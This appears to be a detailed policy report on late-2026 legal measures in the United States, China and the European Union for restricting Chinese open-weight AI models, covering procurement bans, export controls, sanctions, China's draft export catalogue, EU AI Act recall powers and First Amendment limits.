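Congress has usually restricted Chinese AI through the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The fiscal 2026 act set the 30-day deadline for removing DeepSeek. Section 1651 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would require the Pentagon to ban buying, deploying or using models from a much longer list of developers. Zhou names ten: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi.

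The section also covers derivative models. According to Zhou, a model is a derivative if its weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This is meant to stop a supplier from renaming a Chinese model or altering it slightly to get around the restriction.

A quantized copy is the easiest case because it is the same model at lower precision. Fine-tuning is harder because a company can retrain a model lightly or heavily, and the term "substantially" has no numerical threshold.

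Including distillation extends the definition furthest. A developer can train a new model from scratch on a Chinese model's answers without using any of that model's weights. Nvidia, for example, trained its 2025 Llama Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Whether the Pentagon could use such a model would depend on how much training on Chinese answers counted as substantial. A security argument for including distillation is that a new model may learn some of the older one's biases. But the rule would also exclude models that had learned only mathematics or programming from Chinese answers.

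The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) would prohibit agencies across the federal government from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern", and from acquiring software that relies on them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced it on 1 October 2026. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules. According to Zhou, the bill has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

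Anysphere's coding model, Composer 2, shows how these definitions differ. Anysphere built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

| Measure | Test for a product based on a Chinese model | Would it cover Composer 2? | Would it cover a new model trained on Chinese answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | Developed using DeepSeek implementations | No, because Kimi is not a DeepSeek model | Unclear, and only if the answers came from DeepSeek |
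| Section 1651 | Substantially derived from a restricted model | Very probably | Yes, if the derivation is substantial |
| China FIREWALL Act | Relies on a restricted model | Yes, if Moonshot counts as a foreign entity of concern | Unclear |

Under both bills, the main penalty for companies would be lost government sales, not fines or prison. That may be a small threat to a firm that earns little from the government. A large software company is more exposed because it may not want to maintain one version of its product for agencies and another for everyone else.

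Neither measure was law in early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had passed one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, and expected to release the final text within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It was not yet public whether negotiators had kept section 1651. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the section will very probably become law if it is in the final text.

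The FIREWALL Act has worse prospects in this Congress because it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers by wide margins, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democratic control wouldn't necessarily end the bill's chances, because Gottheimer is a Democrat and the leaders of both parties on the House China committee backed a similar bill in June 2025 (Baksh and Friedman, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, 2025).

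The Pentagon also keeps the 1260H list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military. In June it accused Alibaba, Baidu and others of such support, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The list restricts Pentagon contracts with these companies but doesn't bar private Americans from using their products. Alibaba sued, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cites Reuters.

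### Why the Entity List fits poorly

The Entity List, the sanction that officials and reporters mention most often, would do little to stop Americans from using Chinese weights. The Commerce Department can list a foreign party if it finds that the party's activities threaten American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending that party goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations then needs a licence. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

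An American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing a file from Moonshot, not exporting one. The download requires sending the company only an ordinary web request, and a user who gets the file from Hugging Face may have no contact with Moonshot at all. Running a copy on one's own computer exports nothing either.

The export regulations also generally exclude software and technology that the developer has published without restricting who may pass them on. So even if an American sent K3's public weights to someone abroad, the regulations would probably not apply.

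The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, but Americans went on downloading its models. Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate its own breach in July 2026, and CAISI tested the same model. In November the House Homeland Security Committee mentioned Zhipu's listing and warned that anyone could get its newest weights.

A listing can also keep a developer from buying American chips, which may slow its next model. An American cloud company would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished software to help K3 run faster. These effects matter if the purpose is to slow Chinese development, but they do almost nothing about models that are already public.

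*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, citing a "significant risk" of involvement in chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips. The listing does not cover Alibaba's Qwen models, which American companies can still use.

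### The June directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used export law more aggressively against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

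An export normally means sending something out of the country, but the regulations also cover giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Showing certain designs to a foreign engineer in California can therefore require an export licence.

Anthropic's foreign customers sent prompts to its servers and got answers back, but never received the weights. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated remote use of computers and software as a service, which does not in itself export the software. The June directive instead treated access to a model as an export of the model.

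If that theory is correct, the government can control who uses a closed American model by sending its developer a letter, without a new statute or general rule. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down, so the episode doesn't show whether a court would accept the theory.

The directive is a weaker precedent for open weights. Nvidia hosts Kimi K3 on its platform, and the Commerce Department could in principle tell it that serving K3 to foreign customers is an export. Nvidia could argue that the regulations don't cover K3 because its weights are published. Even if Nvidia lost that argument, foreign customers could download K3 themselves.

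The government has more power over an American developer before the developer publishes its weights. Until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, the weights were unpublished software on its servers. The Commerce Department might have told Amazon that it needed a licence to share them with foreigners, which would have included posting them on a public website. But under the regulations, the owner of software can generally publish it, and the controls then no longer apply. The department could close that gap by writing an exception for powerful model weights. In 2020 it did something similar for computer files that can directly produce a firearm, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online.

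Such an exception would bind American developers but not Moonshot, so by itself it would leave Americans with fewer domestic models and the same Chinese ones. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

### Treasury sanctions

Treasury sanctions would restrict more of the dealings between American users and a Chinese developer. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and let the Treasury block the property of the people or companies behind it. Americans then generally cannot pay a blocked company, provide it with services or buy from it.

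Treasury might not need a new emergency declaration to impose the sanctions for distillation that Bessent raised in July. A 2015 executive order already allows sanctions for certain cyber-enabled thefts of trade secrets. To use it against Moonshot, Treasury would have to argue that harvesting a model's answers through fraudulent accounts was such a theft. That would be harder to argue for distillation without fraud, because the answers a paying customer receives are hardly secret.

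Sanctions would immediately end paid subscriptions to Moonshot's own service. Hugging Face would probably have to close the company's account. Large American hosts that sell access to K3.1 Pro would also have trouble, because Moonshot's licence requires them to sign a separate agreement, which sanctions would forbid.

Sanctions on Moonshot have an uncertain effect on copies of its model already on people's computers. Users don't need to pay or contact Moonshot, and it granted the free licence before the sanctions. But Moonshot still claims rights in the weights, and the government could argue that using them means dealing in blocked property.

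The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Treasury's 2022 sanctions on the service covered programs on a public network that nobody could alter or shut down. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had no power to block those programs because nobody could own them, so they weren't property. Published weights are also beyond anyone's control, but their developer claims and licenses rights to them, so the ruling might not protect them.

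Wilful sanctions violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules. Many companies wouldn't want to risk these penalties, and a cautious bank or cloud provider might drop the models even if its lawyers thought running them was legal. This is the main reason sanctions could affect private use much more than an Entity List designation.

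### Commerce's power over foreign technology

The best legal basis for a ban on private use is a different Commerce Department power, which covers foreign information technology in the American market. President Trump created it by executive order in 2019, under the same emergency-powers act. The department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, if it finds that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk.

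The regulations define a transaction to include acquiring, importing, installing and using the technology. Payment isn't required, so a free download can qualify. The department could prohibit American hosts from serving Chinese models, American hubs from distributing them, or, in principle, anyone in the country from running them. It could also limit the rule to sectors such as power grids and hospitals. The maximum penalties are the same as for sanctions violations.

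In June 2024 the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new sales in the United States from July and updates from the end of September. People who had already installed the software could keep using it without penalty, although the department advised them to switch. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, so the department could expect most users to switch anyway.

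Under a rule like the one on Kaspersky, Chinese model weights that had already been downloaded would keep working. A company with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could run it for years and would lose access only to later versions. To stop the use of existing copies, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit use outright, which it chose not to do with Kaspersky.

A rule on Chinese models would also need to define derivatives. The department could use the definition in section 1651, but a private company that misjudged whether a model was a derivative could be fined for running it. That is harsher than section 1651, under which a supplier that makes the same mistake risks losing a contract.

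The supply-chain rules that the department reportedly drafted in 2025 may have relied on this power, which was designed for supply-chain cases. The department had not published any such rule by early December 2026. The power could support either a blanket ban or the selective bans that the White House reportedly preferred.

### Senator Hawley's import ban

The most sweeping proposal, Republican Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, predates the events of 2026. Hawley introduced it in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors. The bill would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and would ban AI exports to China, American investment in Chinese AI and much joint research.

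The bill names no model or company and sets no threshold of capability or risk. Critics pointed out that simply downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an import, and that the penalties for an individual are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In theory, a student who downloaded a small Qwen model for a class project could face the same charge as a company that imported a frontier model.

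Someone who had the weights before the ban took effect would face less legal risk, because the bill targets importing rather than possession or use. Passing a copy to another American would not obviously count as importing. The bill would therefore put people who download from Chinese sites at legal risk while doing little about copies already circulating in the country.

It has not become law and, like the FIREWALL Act, will lapse in January 2027. It matters mainly as an example of how far a ban could go with a broad definition of the prohibited act.

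### Pressure without a prohibition

Officials can also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. According to The Decoder, a source close to the government told Axios that the process was "slower and more durable" than a ban. The source pointed to procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns against American companies that use the models. Another source said the administration could focus on possible backdoors and security flaws.

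A company's lawyers have to plan for the rules that might apply in two years as well as today's. If they expect a ban on Chinese models in government contracts, it may be cheaper to choose an American model now than to replace a Chinese one later. The expected ban may therefore affect the company's choice even if it is never enacted.

Public warnings also put pressure on companies that use the models. In April, when Garbarino and Moolenaar opened their investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, Moolenaar said that the models the companies used "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*). The two chairmen's later letter to DoorDash was milder. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they acknowledged that the models can offer lower costs and an alternative to "a small number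 of proprietary model providers", and they called for tailored safeguards in high-risk uses.

Yeni Şafak reports that seven months of investigation did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because of the models. The models may still be unsafe, since a hidden flaw might go unnoticed. But Moolenaar's April statement was much more definite than the investigation's later findings about these companies.

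The investigation may still have influenced Cursor, Anysphere's coding business, which told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. No law required it to do so. However, SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, bought the company in August, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch. Its plan is suggestive evidence that pressure works, but doesn't show how much the pressure contributed to the decision.

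In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly warned about Chinese companies' efforts to extract capabilities from American models. A bill that advanced in Congress the same month would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The website disclosures that officials were reportedly considering in November would let customers and journalists apply the pressure themselves.

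The liability that the administration reportedly considered for American hosts would come through an executive order. A president can't create new duties for private companies by executive order alone, so the order would need a basis in statute, most likely the emergency-powers act.

Informal pressure lets officials discourage the use of Chinese models without defining what counts as a derivative model, publishing evidence or defending a rule in court. The lack of definitions, evidence and court review is a disadvantage for everyone else. Alibaba could challenge its place on the Pentagon's list before a judge, but a startup whose customers have become nervous about Qwen has no comparable decision to appeal. The pressure also falls mostly on large, visible companies, which usually have the resources to check a model's security, and hardly affects an anonymous user who downloads the same file.

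### What the House chairmen recommended

Garbarino and Moolenaar's report, published on 20 November, makes 12 recommendations, only some of which would impose restrictions. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees had also examined whether American open-weight policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The report found that no American open-weight model could compete with the Chinese ones on both cost and capability.

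The first group of recommendations therefore concerns the American supply of open-weight models. The chairmen want a national initiative with public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would permit American developers of open models to train them using frontier models, which the report accuses Chinese developers of doing through fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably want payment or limits, since the resulting models could compete with theirs.

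The report's second group of proposals would help companies and agencies know which models they are running. It includes standards for identifying a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and components inside a product, and systematic government testing of Chinese models. These measures would make the contractor's inquiry under the DeepSeek order more useful, because a supplier could no longer plausibly claim not to know what its software was built on. But they depend on honest suppliers unless someone can verify a model's origin technically.

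The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work resembles the FIREWALL Act. The chairmen also propose removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. The infrastructure proposal would reach furthest into the private sector, because it could cover a power company that sells nothing to the government. It would probably need a new statute or a rule under the Commerce Department's supply-chain power. The grant condition would be easier to impose, but it would only stop agencies and utilities from buying the models with grant money, and open weights are often free.

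Under the remaining proposals, CISA would coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and an independent board would investigate the serious ones. The chairmen want tougher action against unauthorised distillation of American models and closer scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories. They also ask for common standards with allies and warn against regulation heavy enough to hinder American innovation.

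Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the report matters because it explains the risk that the United States will fail to compete in cheap open models. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says companies and utilities will always overlook security for a lower upfront cost. If he is right, bills of materials and warnings will not be enough for infrastructure, which will need either a binding rule or a cheaper American model.

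Congress had enacted none of the recommendations when the report came out, and both chairmen will lose their positions when Democrats take control of the House in January. The ban on federal use is the most likely to survive the change, because it has sponsors in both parties and DHS can extend the DeepSeek order without a new law. The infrastructure ban will be harder to enact because it would impose costs on private operators, who may not have an equally cheap American model to switch to.

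## Restrictions in China and the European Union

The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can stop Chinese developers from publishing a model's weights. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology took a step towards such controls on 16 October 2026, when they proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted.

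The European Union's AI Act mostly requires developers to document and test their models, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model.

### What the Chinese draft covers

The ministries have revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 version, one part lists technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances. A much longer part lists restricted technologies, which need an export licence. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

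Six of the 23 new AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibitions include AI that generates malicious code and rewrites it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance AI agents built mainly for such systems, and large models that are trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and used to provide services.

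The restricted entries matter more for open-weight models. The main entry covers the core technology of powerful large models, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design and methods for faster training or inference. Other entries cover AI that finds software vulnerabilities, computing clusters and the design of advanced chips.

### One threshold is enough

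The main entry would cover a large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten.

Press accounts differed on which models the size test covers. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, said it applies to models trained on "important data", the category below core data. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, mentioned no such condition. If Bloomberg's account is right, Moonshot could avoid the size test by not training on important data.

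The draft's wording supports the Associated Press's account. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics that quotes the Chinese text, treats the three tests as alternatives, as do Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Training on important data is a separate entry with its own exceptions. A model is exempt from that entry if the important data is lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that an exempt model can still fall under the main entry, which would make little sense if both conditions had to hold for the controls to apply.

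The 0.1% allowance would still permit 30 billion tokens of important data in a model trained on 30 trillion tokens. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model stayed within the allowance, since companies such as Moonshot don't disclose their training data.

Of the three tests, the one for training compute currently catches nothing. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. This is partly because Chinese developers have less computing power, and partly because their largest models use only some of their parameters at a time, a design called mixture of experts. A common estimate of training compute is

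operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, according to its name, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure) would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would have needed about 4.3 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

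The size test is based on total parameters, so it applies to this model. It also applies to Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. In October, no model from DeepSeek or Z.ai was large enough to meet it, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to be. Developers choose the parameter count, so they could avoid the test by keeping a model just under 2 trillion.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none of them. The ranking can be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably too small to meet the size test, but its hacking ability might put it in a top ten for cyber skills.

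Suppose a developer has an unpublished model with 1.9 trillion parameters that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The model is just under the size threshold and at 30% of the compute threshold. As long as it stays outside every top ten, the main entry would not require the developer to get a licence to send the weights abroad, but the developer would still have to check the entries on important data and agents.

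If the model then took first place in a narrow public ranking, such as one for answering medical questions, the developer would probably need a licence, even though the weights hadn't changed. In ChinaTalk's reading, a top-ten place on any single measure could be enough, and according to the National Law Review, the ranking that counts is the one at the time of export. A delivery to a hospital in Singapore could therefore need no licence in March but require one in April. The developer might argue that the ranking's publisher isn't a mainstream testing organisation, and the draft provides no way to settle that question.

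If the developer had published the weights in March, the controls would not cover them in April because they would already be public. The new ranking would then affect only what the developer had kept private, such as its training code.

### The registration duty

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies on a Commerce Ministry website before it takes place. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions.

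Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report the recipient, the destination, the technology's use and the expected value of the export, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

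According to the National Law Review, registration is a filing, not an approval. It gives the ministries information they could use when deciding what to license, but doesn't by itself let them refuse an export.

An early test was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, 19 days after the duty began. A public licence that lets foreigners use the weights seems to count as licensing technology abroad, which triggers the duty. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. But it is unsettled which activities exporters must register, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, and if it did, it presumably had trouble naming the recipient.

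The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg still called it a draft, and there is no sign that the ministries have since adopted a final version.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

Under the draft, publishing a new model's weights would almost certainly count as an export if the model met one of the thresholds. In answers to journalists reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences, and an upload wouldn't need a licence if it weren't an export.

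The draft excludes technology that is already public, but the National Law Review points out that this exclusion wouldn't cover a first release. China would therefore require a licence before publication, whereas American export regulations generally don't.

The ministry's answers treat other ways of supplying a restricted model differently:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
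| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the large-model controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls, but the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
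| Publishes new weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| Leaves published weights online | Outside the controls |
| Exports a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

If the automatic licences work as the ministry describes, the draft would favour open models over closed ones in one respect. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to let an American cloud company run an unpublished model. If Alibaba published the weights under an automatic licence, the cloud company could download them without seeking Beijing's approval.

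The ministry says that automatic licensing would basically let developers export as soon as they file. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that the meaning is clear. He also warned that new compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies, Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The ministries haven't yet said who would qualify or how the procedure would work.

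Even if licences were granted quickly, requiring them would give Beijing notice of each major release and a chance to intervene. Officials could slow the release of the most capable models without changing any threshold, by delaying licences or narrowing who qualifies for them. Foreign users would then lose access to future versions.

It is also unclear how the rules would apply to a developer who published first on a Chinese hub such as GitCode. The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. An upload to Hugging Face clearly meets that test. An upload to a server in China doesn't meet it directly, but foreigners may be able to download the weights from there. Because the weights would already be public, a foreigner might not need a licence to copy them to Hugging Face. To close this gap, the final rules would have to treat the Chinese upload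 as an export.

Experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, defend the draft as routine and say that companies can still export restricted technologies lawfully. The exemptions for online services and published technology support this view. But ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for published technology encourages companies to rush to release large models before the rule is final, although the rule is meant to prevent uncontrolled proliferation.

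### How Chinese developers responded

Ding and Anderson say that Alibaba's closed Qwen flagship and the weaker cyber abilities of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came after the government's draft proposal. The timing suggests that the proposal contributed less to these changes than this order of events implies.

Moonshot almost certainly decided to remove cybersecurity data from its training material before the announcement. It began selling K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministries published the draft, and training a model of that size takes much longer. Z.ai did its safety work on GLM-5.3 even earlier, in August, and this included warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

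However, developers may have known about the draft rules before the public did. The Commerce Ministry says it listened to major companies before it published the draft, so Moonshot could have been preparing for the rules, though no published account establishes that it was.

Tencent's case is harder to judge because it released Hy4 in early November, and a developer can weaken a model's cyber functions by fine-tuning it late in development. The draft gave Tencent a reason to do so, because it would not allow automatic licences for the prohibited malicious-code technology, and a strong general-purpose model might fall under that entry if it could write and disguise malware. But Tencent would also have wanted to avoid criticism similar to what followed GLM-5.3, and its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was publicly warning about misuse that month.

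Alibaba may have withheld its weights in response to the draft, since it could have made that decision within days. But the draft didn't require Alibaba to withhold them, and it offered automatic licences for open releases. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since customers who can't download the model have to pay for access. It had kept earlier flagships closed too, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September.

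The registration duty is the only change that the announcement certainly caused. The draft may have influenced Tencent and Alibaba, but safety concerns and commercial interests could also explain their behaviour.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but couldn't eliminate the risk.

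### Europe's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including one based in China. Its duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. All such developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

Developers of open models don't have to maintain technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

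Many open-weight licences fail this test. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial licences for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro probably doesn't qualify, because it requires large companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement.

A developer loses the exemption completely if its model has what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the European threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are above the European threshold, as is the 1.9-trillion-parameter model in the example above, regardless of its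 ranking.

Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Some of these duties are hard to apply to open weights. Protection against theft has no purpose once the weights are public. Moonshot can report incidents on its own service but may never hear about one on a hospital's private server.

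### What a recall can mean for copied weights

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model, demand that the developer comply with the Act and, if it finds a serious and substantiated systemic risk, demand measures to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making any of these demands, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the developer and make its promises binding. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

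The Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product-safety law. It defines them for AI systems (finished products that may contain a model) but not for models themselves. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers. Recalling a system means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

Both are easy for a closed model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 in Europe much as it did worldwide after the American directive in June. For an open-weight model, only partial withdrawal is realistic.

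If the European Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3.1 Pro, the company could stop selling access in Europe, delete its official uploads and publish a warning. It could also end its separate agreements with large hosting companies, and that might remove the model from the biggest commercial services. But it couldn't disable a copy on a German hospital's server or delete copies that others had uploaded to Hugging Face.

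The order wouldn't bind those people either, because this power applies to the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning take far less. A recall of K3.1 Pro could therefore leave thousands of altered copies online, with Moonshot as the only provider the Commission could address.

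The Commission could reasonably interpret recall as requiring the developer to take every step it still can. Moonshot would then comply by notifying its known customers and asking hubs to remove copies, even if many copies survived. If the Commission instead required every copy to be returned or disabled, Moonshot could not comply.

Restricting availability is more practical for future releases. A developer can exclude Europe in its licence, as Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models, although Europeans can still download the files from elsewhere. The Commission may also learn of a model before its release, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. If the Commission then persuades the developer to delay publication or remove a dangerous ability before release, there will be no public copies of the dangerous version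 to recall.

National regulators can also act on copies already in use by ordering companies to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that poses a risk, whoever built the underlying model. Such an order could stop a supplier from selling diagnostic software built on K3.1 Pro to the German hospital. It would do little about a hobbyist with the same weights, since the Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to purely personal use.

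## Free speech and other legal limits on a ban

By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether model weights are speech under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If they are, the government would need strong reasons to stop Americans from publishing, hosting or possessing them. Otherwise, Congress could regulate them much as it regulates other dangerous products.

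A customer that lost access to Anthropic's models under the June directive sued within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The suit may not produce a free-speech ruling, because it disputes only what export-control law covers, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Anthropic won a separate First Amendment case after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. giga.law's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that Judge Rita Lin mostly sided with the company. That case was about retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

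### How courts test a restriction on speech

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the restricted activity at all. A challenger who wins on that point can still lose the case, because governments may restrict speech for good enough reasons. How good the reasons must be depends on the law:

| Level of scrutiny | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law doesn't burden speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it |
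| Intermediate | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important aim, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
| Strict | The law targets speech because of its subject or message | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

Judges are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing until an official or a court gives permission. They presume these restraints are invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government warned that this would harm national security.

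### From encryption code to printable guns

The first important cases about computer code concerned export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs.

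That ruling has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Other courts still cite its reasoning.

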